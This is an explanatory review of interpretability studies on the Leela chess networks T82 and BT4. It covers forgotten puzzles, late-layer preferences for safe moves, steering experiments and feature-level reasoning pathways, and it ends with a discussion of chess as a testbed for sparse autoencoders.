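A network that looks ahead may still play a different move from the one its look-ahead supports. Sandmann and colleagues read a move out of Leela's T82 after every layer and found thousands of "forgotten puzzles", in which the right move ranks first partway through the network but not at the end. In the November 2026 version of their paper, they argue that Leela's late layers favour safe moves over the sacrifices and checks that solve puzzles.

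### Reading a move after every layer

The logit lens needs some adapting before it works on Leela. In many transformers, each layer simply adds its results to the residual stream. T82 also normalizes the stream after every addition:

h′ = Norm(α h + attention(h))

next h = Norm(α h′ + feed-forward(h′))

Here h is a square's vector and α is a constant, about 2.34. Norm gives the vector's numbers a standard mean and spread, multiplies each by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. The policy output was trained on vectors that had been through all 30 of these steps, but a vector from layer 6 has been through fewer than half.

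To read layer 6, Sandmann and colleagues set the attention and feed-forward outputs of all later layers to zero but keep those layers' normalization steps and learned scales. They remove the biases, which they count as contributions from later layers. Keeping them would change the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The method has no trained parts. A common alternative trains a decoder to predict the final policy from an earlier layer, but this training would hide the disagreements that define a forgotten puzzle.

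The researchers then had each layer's readout play 6,400 games in a tournament, as well as games against other programs on Lichess.

| Move read after | Tournament Elo | Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 545 |
| L0 | 609 | 631 |
| L5 | 993 | 815 |
| L11 | 1117 | 946 |
| L12 | 1356 | 1205 |
| L13 | 1670 | 1482 |
| Output (L14) | 2268 | 2099 |

From L5 to L11 the tournament rating rises by only 124 points. The last three layers add 1,151, more than half of it from the final layer. The steep rise begins at L12, which contains the look-ahead head L12H12. But a low rating shows only that the policy output can decode little from a layer, so L11 may contain much that later layers have yet to put into a form the policy output can use.

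The late layers don't suppress every sacrifice, and in one solved puzzle they promote a knight sacrifice that sets up a fork. White's knight gives check on d6, a pawn captures it, and White's bishop then captures on c6 with another check and wins the queen. Through most of the middle layers, the top choice is a trade of queens. The knight move has a probability of 1.7% after L12, 24.4% after L13 and 65.3% at the output.

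### Puzzles that lose their solution

A puzzle is forgotten if the correct first move is Leela's top choice after some intermediate layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of them from Lichess and, like Jenner and colleagues, used a weak network to filter out easy puzzles. The weak network had to give the first move less than 5% probability and the opponent's reply more than 70%. Leela had to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% in the position where it is played, which shows it can play the rest of the line. The set leaves out mates in one, although Leela forgets some of those too. Four other Leela networks of various sizes also forget puzzles.

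The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the set. In 68.3% of the set, Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. The table follows one puzzle through the network. In this puzzle, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check, and every other move loses.

| Move | After L0 | After L12 | After L13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
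| Qxf1+ (the solution) | 45.7% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Qxh2+, Qxg3+ and Qxh4 together | 52.3% | 5.9% | 16.1% | 0.6% |
| Qc8 (Leela's choice) | 0.02% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Qd7 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

After L0, Qxf1+ already ranks first, but only barely ahead of three other queen captures. A crude bias towards captures would explain this, and it would be enough for the puzzle to count as forgotten. By L12 the network has separated the good capture from the bad ones, which such a bias can't explain. The definition of a forgotten puzzle doesn't distinguish between these cases. Since 98.3% of the solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, some of the 8,648 puzzles may count as forgotten only because an early layer happened to favour the right kind of move.

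A stricter criterion requires the solution to still rank first after L13, just before the output. This holds for 3,781 of the puzzles (43.7%). In the rest, another move had already overtaken the solution.

The value output gives mixed evidence on whether Leela has found the win. When the researchers play the solution and run the network on the new position, the output rates that position above the alternative in 97.0% of the puzzles, but this is a second pass with the key move already on the board. On the original puzzle position, the average forecast is a 21.6% chance of a win, 42.1% of a draw and 36.3% of a loss. In the Qxf1+ puzzle, the win probability is 1.4% before the move and 99.8% after it.

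Sandmann and colleagues explain the low forecasts by relating the value of a position to the moves the policy would play from it:

V(position) ≈ Σ over moves of (probability of the move) × V(position after the move)

For wins in forgotten puzzles, the left side averages 21.6% and the right side 23.0%. The value is therefore consistent with a policy that usually misses the solution. More than half of the right side comes from the small probability the policy still assigns to the correct move.

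This makes the two outputs consistent, but the forecast is still inaccurate. The value output was trained on games played with tree search, which almost always finds these solutions, so a good forecast would be close to the 75.6% average win probability that the network gives after the solution. Both outputs miss the win, even if an earlier layer found it. Reading the value after L12 would show whether the network ever evaluated the position as winning or only favored the move.

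The same measurements are relevant to the dispute over composed chess problems. Leela's average win probability is 63.0% on 23,601 filtered puzzles that it solves, compared with about 40% on the composed mates it solved. Its evaluation reflects the win more often in puzzles from real games, but the two sets differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why.

### Look-ahead behind a wrong move

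If Leela went wrong because it failed to look ahead, the signs of look-ahead should be missing from these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by repeating the patching, ablation and probing experiments. They had to change how they chose the second board for patching, because the original study required the correct move's probability to fall below 10%, and in many forgotten puzzles it is already below 10%. They instead required the move's log-odds to fall by at least 1.

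In the 5,597 puzzles that suited the patching analysis, the third move's target square again mattered more than unrelated squares. The researchers counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching this square lowered the correct move's log-odds more than 95% of patches to random squares did. By that standard, they estimated that 85.9% of the puzzles show look-ahead.

In 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting the L12H12 link between the target squares of the third and first moves had a larger effect than cutting all the head's other 4,095 links at once. In the Qxf1+ example, cutting that one link lowered the solution's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Leela wouldn't play the move at either probability, but the link still supports it. Of four other heads that Cruz had connected with look-ahead, L12H17 and L13H3 behave similarly here, while L11H13 and L11H10 have no visible effect.

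The probes recovered the third move in forgotten puzzles with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on these puzzles, so their third moves may simply be harder to guess. The researchers had to tell the probe where the correct first move lands, since Leela doesn't choose that move.

None of this shows that look-ahead made the solution the top-ranked move in the first place. A more direct test is to cut the link and read the policy after L13. This test covered 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the solution ranked first at that point.

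| Links cut | Solution loses first place after L13 |
|---|---|
| L12H12, third move's target to first move's target | 29.9% |
| The other 4,095 links in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The most heavily weighted other link in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The third-to-first link in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |

The controls change the top move fairly often because the lead is usually small: the solution's median probability after L13 is only 39% in these puzzles. Still, the gap between 44.4% and the matching two-head control's 7.5% is good evidence that look-ahead often decides which move leads at L13. The researchers reasonably call their rates lower bounds, because the information can also travel by other routes, but in the other half of the cases the solution could equally have led for simpler reasons. The abstract's claim that look-ahead "operates normally" is well supported as a statement about averages, but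 too strong for any particular forgotten puzzle.

### A late preference for safe moves

Something after L12 must favour the replacement moves. To find out what kind of moves each layer favours, Sandmann and colleagues used the same Stockfish 8 terms that McGrath and colleagues had probed for in AlphaZero, but applied them to the policy instead of the activations. For a concept c, such as the safety of the player's own king, they compute how much each legal move m would change Stockfish's score. They then average these changes, weighting each move by its probability at layer ℓ:

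concept preference at layer ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Suppose a position has only two legal moves. A sacrifice lowers the king-safety score by 40 hundredths of a pawn, and a quiet move raises it by 10. If a middle layer gives the sacrifice a probability of 80%, its preference for king safety is 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × 10 = −30. If the output gives the sacrifice 10%, the figure is 0.1 × (−40) + 0.9 × 10 = +5. The preference for king safety rises by 35 hundredths of a pawn because probability has shifted from the sacrifice to the quiet move.

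On average across 10,000 positions from games between computer programs, the policy in early and middle layers favours moves that threaten the opponent's pieces and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11 on, it shifts towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. The shift coincides with the steep rise in playing strength.

That coincidence allows a less interesting explanation. A weak policy often leaves pieces undefended, which increases the opponent's threats. As the readout improves from 1117 to 2268 Elo, it will make fewer such mistakes and score as safer, even if the network has no general preference for safe moves. Computing the same averages for the moves that tree search prefers would provide a benchmark. If the output's moves are safer than the search's, the output is too cautious. If they are about equally safe, the late layers are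 just improving the network's play, and the harm to puzzles is a side effect.

### Pushing the policy towards risk

The steering experiment tests whether a preference for safety makes Leela abandon solutions it has found. Sandmann and colleagues first compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activations most increases the output's preference for a concept. They average it over 10,000 ordinary positions and all 64 squares to get a single direction of 768 numbers. They then add this direction to every square's vector at a chosen layer, or subtract it. The strength of the change, α, is a fraction of the average length of the activations.

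They tried steering at every layer and at 12 strengths on a general set of 10,000 puzzles. To keep lucky settings from inflating the results, they chose the strength on a random half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half, repeating this for 200 splits. Unsteered, Leela solves 88.6%. The best result was 92.4%, from steering at L13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats.

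With α fixed at −0.5, this push solves 519 additional puzzles and loses 129. It recovers 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set. The same push, unchanged, recovers 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles after excluding the 53 that also appear in the general set.

An α of −0.5 makes the added vector half as long as a typical activation vector. This push is much larger than Schut and colleagues' pushes in AlphaZero, which added at most 1%. Yet the network still solves nearly all the puzzles it solved before, so the push can't have done much general damage.

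It is harder to say what the push does. Its direction comes from the policy's own output, so pushing against it should, almost by construction, move probability from moves that reduce the opponent's threats to moves that don't. At L13, only one layer is left to change the effect. In a puzzle, the answer is usually a sacrifice and the move that replaces it is usually quiet, so this shift will often restore the answer. It would do so whether the network had a distinct preference for safety or had lowered each sacrifice's probability for a separate reason.

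The same push also solves 34.4% of the puzzles that Leela had not solved at any layer. Those puzzles had no earlier solution to override, so part of the benefit must come from making sharp moves more likely in general. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles is consistent with an override, but their solutions probably also start closer to being the top move. The median final probability of those solutions is 15.9%, so a modest push can be enough.

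As one of three controls, Sandmann and colleagues tuned fifty random directions in the same way, and these did much worse on average. The pin study showed that this is a weak comparison. Stockfish's other concepts provide a better one. Several of them also raised the solve rate above the random baseline, but when the researchers used the data to choose among all the concepts, they selected a safety-related one in all 200 splits. In 180 of them, it was the opponent's threats at L13.

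The third control tests whether the concepts merely track types of move. Steering towards captures and checks would help with puzzles even if it had nothing to do with risk. The researchers measured how well each concept separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other candidates. Concepts that separated them better tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety-related concepts steered better than this relationship predicts, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical prediction error for the remaining concepts.

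The exception is the safety of the player's own king, the most obvious safety concept of the four. It helps only in the last layers and reaches 90.9%, just above the predicted value. Two of the three successful concepts, the player's own threats and the weakness of the opponent's king, measure aggression. The experiment could therefore equally be evidence that Leela attacks too little in puzzles or that it protects itself too much. When the choice is between a sacrifice and a retreat, the two descriptions are often equivalent, but they suggest different mechanisms.

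Steering at an early layer gives the best evidence that the problem is an override. Steering at L2 towards attacks on the opponent's king solves 92.1% of the puzzles, almost as many as the best steering at L13. In the 240 forgotten puzzles it recovers, the solution's probability stays close to its unsteered course through the middle layers, where early steering would be expected to strengthen it. About three quarters of the gain in log-odds arises in the final layer. Selecting puzzles where steering succeeded guarantees that the solution gained somewhere, but not that it gained so late.

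### What search would have taught the network

Leela's policy learns to imitate tree search, not to solve puzzles. If the search rarely visited these sacrifices, the policy would be imitating it correctly by giving them little probability, and the training would be at fault. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search used in training on every forgotten puzzle. The search ran for a median of 861 visits. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the solution, which was the most-visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

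Training on these positions would therefore have rewarded the solution. By the error measure used in training, the policy read after L13 is closer to the search's visits than the final policy is in 77.5% of the puzzles, so in those cases the last layer makes the network worse at the task it was trained on. On solved puzzles, L13 is closer in only 7.3%.

The positions probably never occurred in training. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the late layers apply a preference that works well in ordinary games but fails in these positions. However, they ran the search with T82, whose training data came from an earlier network that may have found fewer of the solutions. That could explain a few of the puzzles but hardly 99.4% of them.

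The final layer's mistake also makes the full engine slower to find the solution. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the search below the move so far, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to all the moves in the position, and n is the number of visits to this move. The factor c grows slowly with the number of visits. A low P delays serious exploration of a move. Once the search has explored the move, the value of the resulting position raises Q, and P matters less.

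The researchers ran the engine with the normal policy and with the policy read after L13, leaving the value output unchanged. When limited to one position, the engine plays the policy's top move.

| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles, final policy | Forgotten puzzles, L13 policy | Solved puzzles, final policy | Solved puzzles, L13 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
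| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

The first row largely reflects how the researchers chose the puzzles, since Leela's final policy misses every forgotten puzzle and finds every solved one by definition. In the later rows, when the engine searches eight positions, the final policy makes it miss about a fifth of the forgotten puzzles. By 800 positions the difference has almost gone, so the override matters much more when Leela plays from a single pass than when it plays in a tournament.

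On the solved puzzles, the final layer corrects nearly a quarter of L13's first choices. Later layers also correct mistakes made earlier in the network. In one solved puzzle, a queen check that loses the queen for nothing is the top choice after L9 and L10, at nearly 50%, but falls below 3% by L12. A network that relied more on its middle layers would keep some good sacrifices, but also many bad ones. A tournament between the steered and unsteered networks would show how much the push towards risk weakens play in ordinary games, where far fewer positions contain a winning sacrifice.

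### The missing mechanism

Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found how the network implements a safety preference, but they think the final feed-forward layer reshapes the policy most. Its outputs are far larger than those of any earlier feed-forward layer. They compare this reshaping with overrides in language models, where late layers can also displace a correct answer.

Stockfish's terms are also proxies. They describe a position one move later, so they count a sound sacrifice and a blunder as equally unsafe if both leave the same threats on the board. The network may draw distinctions that these terms miss. For example, it might rank a sacrifice lower because its prediction of the follow-up is uncertain, which would look like caution on all four measures. In that case, the late layers would be discounting the look-ahead itself, and the size of the override should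 depend on how clearly a probe can read the third move. If the cause is instead a general bias toward safe moves, the size should depend on how risky the solution is. The forgotten puzzles vary in both respects, so the two predictions could be compared on existing data.

A transcoder for the last layer would allow a more direct test. If features there respond to exposed kings or undefended pieces, removing those features should restore the forgotten sacrifices without changing the network's answers to puzzles with quiet solutions.

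## Tracing a mating attack through Leela, feature by feature

Lin and colleagues trained transcoders for every layer of BT4, a larger and newer Leela network than T82. They also split its attention layers into sparse features, so they could follow a fact about the board from the square where it first appears to the move it supports. Their main example is a position where White can give checkmate immediately but BT4 rates another move slightly higher.

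### Splitting attention into features

Transcoders cover only the feed-forward layers, so they can't show how information travels between squares. Monroe and colleagues' transcoder for Maia-3 has the same limitation. In chess networks, transcoders may miss most of the interesting computation. The Lc0 developers gained very little strength from making the feed-forward layers four times as wide, and they suspect that their transformers don't rely on these layers much.

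To cover attention, Lin and colleagues used low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, developed for language models. An ordinary attention head in BT4 carries 32 numbers from one square to another. A Lorsa feature carries only one, and always writes it along the same direction in the residual stream. For a feature *h*, a receiving square *i* and sending squares *j*:

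value sent by square j: v_j = w_V · x_j

feature strength at square i: z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

layer output at square i: Σ z_i w_O, over the 30 features with the largest z_i

Here x_j is the sending square's vector, A_ij is the feature's attention weight, w_V is the direction it reads and w_O is the direction it writes. Each term A_ij v_j is one sending square's contribution. For example, if d3 has a value of 5 and the attention weight from h7 to d3 is 0.8, then d3 contributes 4 to the feature's strength on h7. Researchers can therefore see both where a feature is active and where its information came from.

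Each Lorsa layer has 16,384 features, the same number as each transcoder, and is trained to match the original attention layer's output as closely as possible. Lin and colleagues kept BT4's geometric bias in the design and started training from the network's own attention matrices.

Heads are split up because a head may not be the right unit of analysis. One head can do several unrelated jobs, and several heads can share one job, which He and colleagues call attention superposition. About 25% of the features they found in a language model were spread across more than one original head. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found that when each feature was restricted to a single head, two to four times as many features had to be active to reach the same accuracy. If chess networks are similar, removing a whole head, as Litman did with L5H5, may remove part of several functions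 at once and leave the rest of each in other heads.

The sparse layers copy the original layers imperfectly. In every layer of BT4, the average error is less than 30% of the size of the original output, and the features explain more than 60% of the output's variation. Explained variation is lowest for attention in the middle layers. The error measure makes the copies look better than explained variation does, because an output with a large constant part is easy to approximate even when the features poorly capture what changes from board to board.

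Such errors can accumulate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a language model whose top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts after cross-layer transcoders replaced all the feed-forward layers. Lin and colleagues avoid much of this problem by changing activations in BT4 itself, so the move probabilities they report come from the real network. But their explanations still leave out anything the features don't capture.

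Some features may also reflect the transcoder more than the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 transcoders for language models in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Many of the features active in later layers closely matched single neurons. The others varied more between training runs and tracked the original layer's computation poorly, although many were still interpretable. Each feed-forward layer in BT4 has 1,536 neurons, less than a tenth the number of transcoder features. Retraining the transcoders from a different random start would show which features in Lin and colleagues' explanations reappear.

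### Building a pathway

Each sparse layer has 30 active features per square, so a single position produces 57,600 feature activations. Lin and colleagues reduce these to a "reasoning pathway" for one move, a graph showing which features affect the move and how those features affect one another.

They first remove each feature's contribution and record the change in the move's probability. In the main example, they keep the 200 features with the largest effects. They then remove the earlier features again and record how the later ones change. With a_j as the normal strength of the later feature, they draw a link from feature *i* to feature *j* if

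effect of removing i on j > 0.1 × a_j

They mostly study moves with a probability above 25%, because the measurements are noisier for unlikely moves. Finally, they group related features and interpret the graph.

To check that removing a feature (α = −1) is a reasonable choice, Lin and colleagues varied α from −2 to 2 for ten random features in each of 100 positions. The top move's probability changed almost linearly with α, with an average correlation of 0.96. This supports using −1 for single features. But most random features probably have small effects, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch. The test therefore provides little evidence about large changes to several important features at once.

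Removing features one at a time can also miss features that have backups. When Lin and colleagues measure links between features, they let the later layers respond normally, so the network may compensate for the removed feature. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* lists such self-repair as a complication for methods that measure downstream effects.

The method isn't specific to chess. In April 2026, the interpretability website Neuronpedia began offering graphs that combine transcoders and Lorsa for the language model Qwen3-1.7B, as Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. But Lin and colleagues' chess findings all come from BT4.

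### Checking labels against the rules of chess

How much a pathway explains depends on how well its features are labeled. Lin and colleagues turned some of their labels into rules that they can check on any board, which Monroe and colleagues did not do for Maia-3. For example, a rule might be that a feature is active on enemy knights, on squares where a pawn can capture, or on squares that a piece can reach within two moves. For a Lorsa feature, a rule can also specify the sender, such as the player's own queen.

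A feature counts as active on a square if its strength exceeds 10% of its maximum. Precision is the share of active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature is active. A detector for the player's own pawns, which matters in the main example, has a precision of 100%. Some tactical features have a precision of only about 70%, which is still well above chance because a rare tactical pattern would fit very few squares chosen at random.

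Recall is often lower than precision. Suppose a feature is active only on enemy knights that a pawn attacks, and the researchers label it "enemy knight". Every activation fits the label, so precision is perfect, but the feature is inactive on most enemy knights, so recall is low. Lin and colleagues think many of their rules are too coarse in this way. Training may also have split one concept among several features, or a more specific feature may activate instead in some cases.

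These explanations are plausible, but low recall could also mean that the label is wrong and merely overlaps with the right one. A narrower rule would help tell the difference. If "enemy knight attacked by a pawn" raises recall without lowering precision, it is a better label.

So far, only people have labeled the features reliably. Lin and colleagues found that language models struggled to interpret them, even when given the board, the active squares and the squares that contributed most. They also found many features easier to understand within a pathway than in isolation. The risk is that someone who already has an explanation for the move may choose labels that fit it.

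### A checkmate that BT4 almost plays

In the main example, White has a queen on h3, a bishop on d3 and pawns on f6 and g2. Black has a king on h8, a pawn on h7, a knight on g7 and a rook on f7. White can give checkmate by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. The king can't take the queen because the bishop protects it along the diagonal, and the rook can't take it because Black's own knight blocks the way.

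BT4 gives this move, Qxh7, a probability of 28.8%, below the pawn capture fxg7+ at 35.8% and slightly above the queen capture Qxd7 at 26.1%. This failure is unusual, since BT4 solves nearly every mate-in-one puzzle. The position is therefore useful for studying competing influences on the network's choice of move, but a poor guide to how BT4 normally finds a mate.

The mate depends first on the bishop's control of h7. Lin and colleagues found three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry information about this control from d3 to h7. When they cut the attention from d3 to h7 in all three, the features became much weaker on h7, but the probability of Qxh7 fell only from 28.75% to 23.35%.

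They attribute the small drop to redundancy, with similar features in several layers serving the same function. The three features write to the residual stream in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. Jermyn and colleagues found related evidence in a language model, where a dictionary covering two attention layers needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries.

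Lin and colleagues then steered all three features with α = −2, and the probability fell to 0.7%. At this strength, the intervention removes the features and also writes their opposite into the residual stream, which may cancel what other features have written in the same direction. That would fit the redundancy explanation.

But the first intervention lowers the log-odds of Qxh7 by about 0.3, and the second by about 4. Some of the difference may come from the unnatural activations that Grant and colleagues warn about. The smaller drop is a cleaner measure of what these three attention links contribute, while the larger one shows that the network is very sensitive to the direction they share. Pushing equally hard along other directions that affect h7 would help show whether the bishop's control is what matters.

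### A rook defence that isn't there

The second, more specific experiment uses a Lorsa feature in the first layer that marks squares an enemy rook covers along its rank. In this position the feature is active on g7, where the knight stands, but not on h7, because the knight blocks the rook. Lin and colleagues copied the feature's strength from g7 to h7, as if the rook also defended the pawn there.

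The probability of Qxh7 fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. This is the right response to the false information, since a rook that defended h7 could capture the queen. The changes in later features also mostly make sense:

| Later feature on h7 | Layer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy knight blocks the rook's protection | 1 | −100% |
| Queen check supported along a diagonal | 1 | −100% |
| Several pieces attack and defend the pawns in front of the king | 1 | −100% |
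| Target square for the queen | 8 | −100% |
| Capture of an enemy pawn with check | 13 | −14.8% |
| Checkmate by the player's queen | 13 | −31.5% |

The first row is particularly convincing because the feature for the knight blocking the rook switches off, as it should if the rook covers h7. The last row is odder because the checkmate feature keeps more than two thirds of its strength, even though Qxh7 would no longer be mate. BT4 may detect the mate partly from other cues, such as the exposed king and the protected queen, which the false defence leaves unchanged.

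*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that steering alone doesn't show that a network uses a concept. The case here is stronger than most because the feature comes with a rule, and copying the feature changes both the move and several related features in the expected direction. Copying other features of similar strength onto h7 would be a useful control. So would copying rook coverage onto a square unrelated to the mate, which should have little effect.

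### What the g2 pawn is doing

The most surprising result involves White's g2 pawn, which plays no part in the mate. Lin and colleagues first took the pawn off the board, then put it back and removed the first-layer feature that detects it. The table gives each move's probability, with its logit in brackets.

| Move | Original | Without the pawn | Without the pawn feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7 (mate) | 28.8% (2.04) | 91.7% (3.59) | 90.6% (3.53) |
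| fxg7+ | 35.8% (2.26) | 0.26% (−2.29) | 1.20% (−0.79) |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% (1.95) | 0.61% (−1.42) | 0.28% (−2.24) |

The last two columns match closely, which is good evidence that the feature represents the pawn. The match is more striking because BT4's input stage gives every square some information about the whole board, so the network might have recovered the information about the pawn from elsewhere.

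Much of the gain in Qxh7's probability comes from the drop in the other two moves' logits. If removing the feature had changed only the logit of Qxh7, the move's probability would have risen to about 64%. If it had changed only the other two logits, the probability would have risen to about 72%. An explanation of the pawn's effect therefore needs to cover both why it makes the other moves attractive and why it makes the mate unattractive.

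Lin and colleagues explain the result as "defensive fixation", in which the pawn makes White's position look secure and so makes BT4 less sensitive to the immediate win. They identify two later features that could connect the pawn to the choice of move. One relates to an exchange of queens and tends to be stronger when the player's queen is protected. Removing the pawn feature weakens this queen-exchange feature by 37%. The other marks possible checks by an enemy rook or queen, and it moves from g2 to g7 when the pawn feature is removed.

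Neither the queen-exchange feature nor the check-threat feature explains much of the effect. Steering the queen-exchange feature with α = −2, a far larger change than a 37% drop, raised the probability of Qxh7 by only 3.62 points. It also raised Qxd7 by 2.03 points, whereas removing the pawn feature almost eliminated that move. Copying the check-threat feature onto g7 lowered the probability of fxg7+ from 35.78% to 32.58%, a small part of its fall to 1.20%. These experiments support a weak link through each feature, but the main route from the pawn to the three moves remains unknown.

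Part of the result also has an ordinary chess explanation. The g2 pawn protects the queen on h3 and shields the king behind it. The label "queen exchange" suggests that the piece on d7 is Black's queen, which attacks h3 along the diagonal. Without the pawn, Black could probably answer fxg7+ by recapturing with the rook, which would give check on the open file. White would have to deal with the check, and Black could then win the queen. BT4 would be right to reject fxg7+ on that board, however it evaluated the mate.

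Monroe and Chalmers describe a similar change in another chess transformer. When they removed a pawn that helped trap a rook, the probability of the trapping move fell from 37% to 4.76%, because the trap no longer worked. BT4's mistake is that it doesn't rank an immediate mate far above the alternatives while the g2 pawn is on the board. "Fixation" doesn't describe this well, because the move BT4 prefers is a capture with check, which is hardly cautious.

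### Do different moves use different features?

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for BT4's two most likely moves across many positions. For each move they took the 100 features with the largest effects, then divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two sets:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This measure makes the overlap look small. If two sets of 100 features share 13, they contain 187 distinct features in total, so the overlap is 13/187, or 7%. The last column converts the published averages into approximate numbers of shared features.

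| Positions | Average overlap | Shared features per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident (top move leads by at least 80 points) | 1.63% | 3 |
| Undecided (top move leads by at most 20 points) | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Random sets of features | 0.17% | 0.3 |

Two further measures show how much removing an earlier feature affects later ones, on average. Cohesion is the effect on features in the same move's pathway, and coupling is the effect on features in the other move's pathway. In confident positions, cohesion is 67.1% and coupling is 1.8%, and cohesion exceeds coupling in the other groups too. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 reasons about candidate moves in parallel, using largely separate sets of features that interact little.

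Some of this separation follows from the policy formula. The formula uses only a move's starting and destination squares, so late features for different moves will mostly be on different squares. Lin and colleagues confirm this in 1,000 positions, where the influence on the top move concentrates on that move's two squares and is almost entirely there by the last layer.

The measure may also count one feature on two squares as two different items. Thirty features on each of 64 squares in 15 layers make 28,800 activations for one kind of sparse layer, and random sets of 100 from that many would overlap by 0.17%, which matches the published baseline. If the measure does count this way, BT4 could use the same "attacked by a bishop" feature on different squares for two moves, and the measured overlap would still be zero.

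Measurement noise may also contribute to the very low figure for confident positions. If the top move leads by at least 80 percentage points, the second move can't have a probability above 10%. This is well below the 25% that Lin and colleagues prefer because their measurements are noisier for unlikely moves. A noisy list of 100 features will have little in common with any other list.

Cohesion has a built-in advantage over coupling because the researchers chose each set of features for its effect on one move, and an early feature often affects a move by changing later features that affect the same move. A fairer comparison might match pairs of features by layer and by distance on the board, so that the pairs differ only in whether both features support the same move.

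"Parallel reasoning" is therefore a reasonable description of largely separate computations for different moves. The separation doesn't mean that BT4 plays out several lines and compares how they end, because a network that recognized each promising move from a familiar pattern would also have separate pathways. The pathways also aren't completely independent, since one feature for a pawn on g2 in the mating position supports two candidate moves and opposes the third.

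### Forks and future moves in other positions

The feature in the appendices closest to a fork is active when the player is going to lose a rook because of a check. A knight that forks king and rook would create this situation, but so would a skewer or a discovered check. The label describes the loss of the rook, not the arrangement of pieces that causes it. Researchers could test whether the feature represents forks by moving the rook out of the knight's reach while leaving the check in place, and then comparing the feature's responses to forks and skewers.

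Lin and colleagues also traced BT4's choice in the puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used to illustrate look-ahead. White sacrifices a knight on g6 and then mates with a rook on h4. The pathway for the knight move includes the h7 pawn's defence of g6 and a group of features on h4 for an attack by a rook, although h4 is still empty. A Lorsa feature in the last layer carries information from h4 to g6, much as L12H12 does in T82.

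These features suggest what T82 may have stored on h4, but they don't show whether BT4 has calculated the mate or only encoded a fact about the current board. If they represent the coming mate, they should weaken when a change elsewhere on the board stops Black from capturing on g6 or lets Black block the rook's check. They should stay much the same after such a change if they only mark a square from which a rook would face the king.

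Another pathway transfers information in a similar way when BT4 defends. The opponent's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and BT4 moves a knight to guard the square. One Lorsa feature carries to h7 the information that a knight can defend it. One layer later, another feature carries this information back to the square where the knight will land.

In the hardest of these positions, BT4 gives a probability of 42.7% to the knight sacrifice Ne5, the only move that keeps White's advantage. A human annotator rated above 2100 might well have missed it. Lin and colleagues interpret the pathway as combining an open file for White's rook, a later queen check on f7 and a likely queen move by Black in reply. If that interpretation is right, BT4's computation includes the opponent's reply, which Cruz found hard to demonstrate by patching squares in T82. Removing the features for Black's reply and measuring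 the change in Ne5's probability would test the interpretation directly.

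## What chess offers interpretability research, and where it falls short

Lin and colleagues could check their feature labels because the rules of chess determine whether a piece can reach a square. Few domains allow this kind of check. If a researcher labels a language model's feature "sarcasm", no program can list every sarcastic sentence in a million documents for comparison. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) made an early case for using chess, which is constrained and deterministic and whose exact state is always known.

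Lichess also publishes millions of labelled puzzles, so researchers can search for specific positions, such as Cruz's puzzles with two good first moves. Engines can judge the moves, which is how Sandmann and colleagues knew that Leela was discarding good moves in the forgotten puzzles. Researchers can also edit a board one piece at a time, as Litman did to separate a fork's two threats. In text, by contrast, changing one word usually also changes the sentence's grammar, tone and likely continuation.

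All these checks concern only the position. An engine can confirm that Ne7+ wins the queen, but not whether a network calculated the win or recognized a pattern. The pin study had an exact label for every board, but its placebo still left the cause of the network's response in doubt.

### Scoring sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activations from a few active features, are hard to evaluate in language models because nobody knows which features a good one should find. Researchers usually measure instead how few features are active at once and how well the network still predicts when the rebuilt activations replace the originals, but neither measure shows whether the features mean anything.

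In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained over 500 autoencoders on a small language model that plays chess and over 500 on one that plays Othello. They then compared the features the autoencoders learned with known properties of the board. For chess, these include 768 facts about which piece stands on which square, plus strategic properties such as forks and pins.

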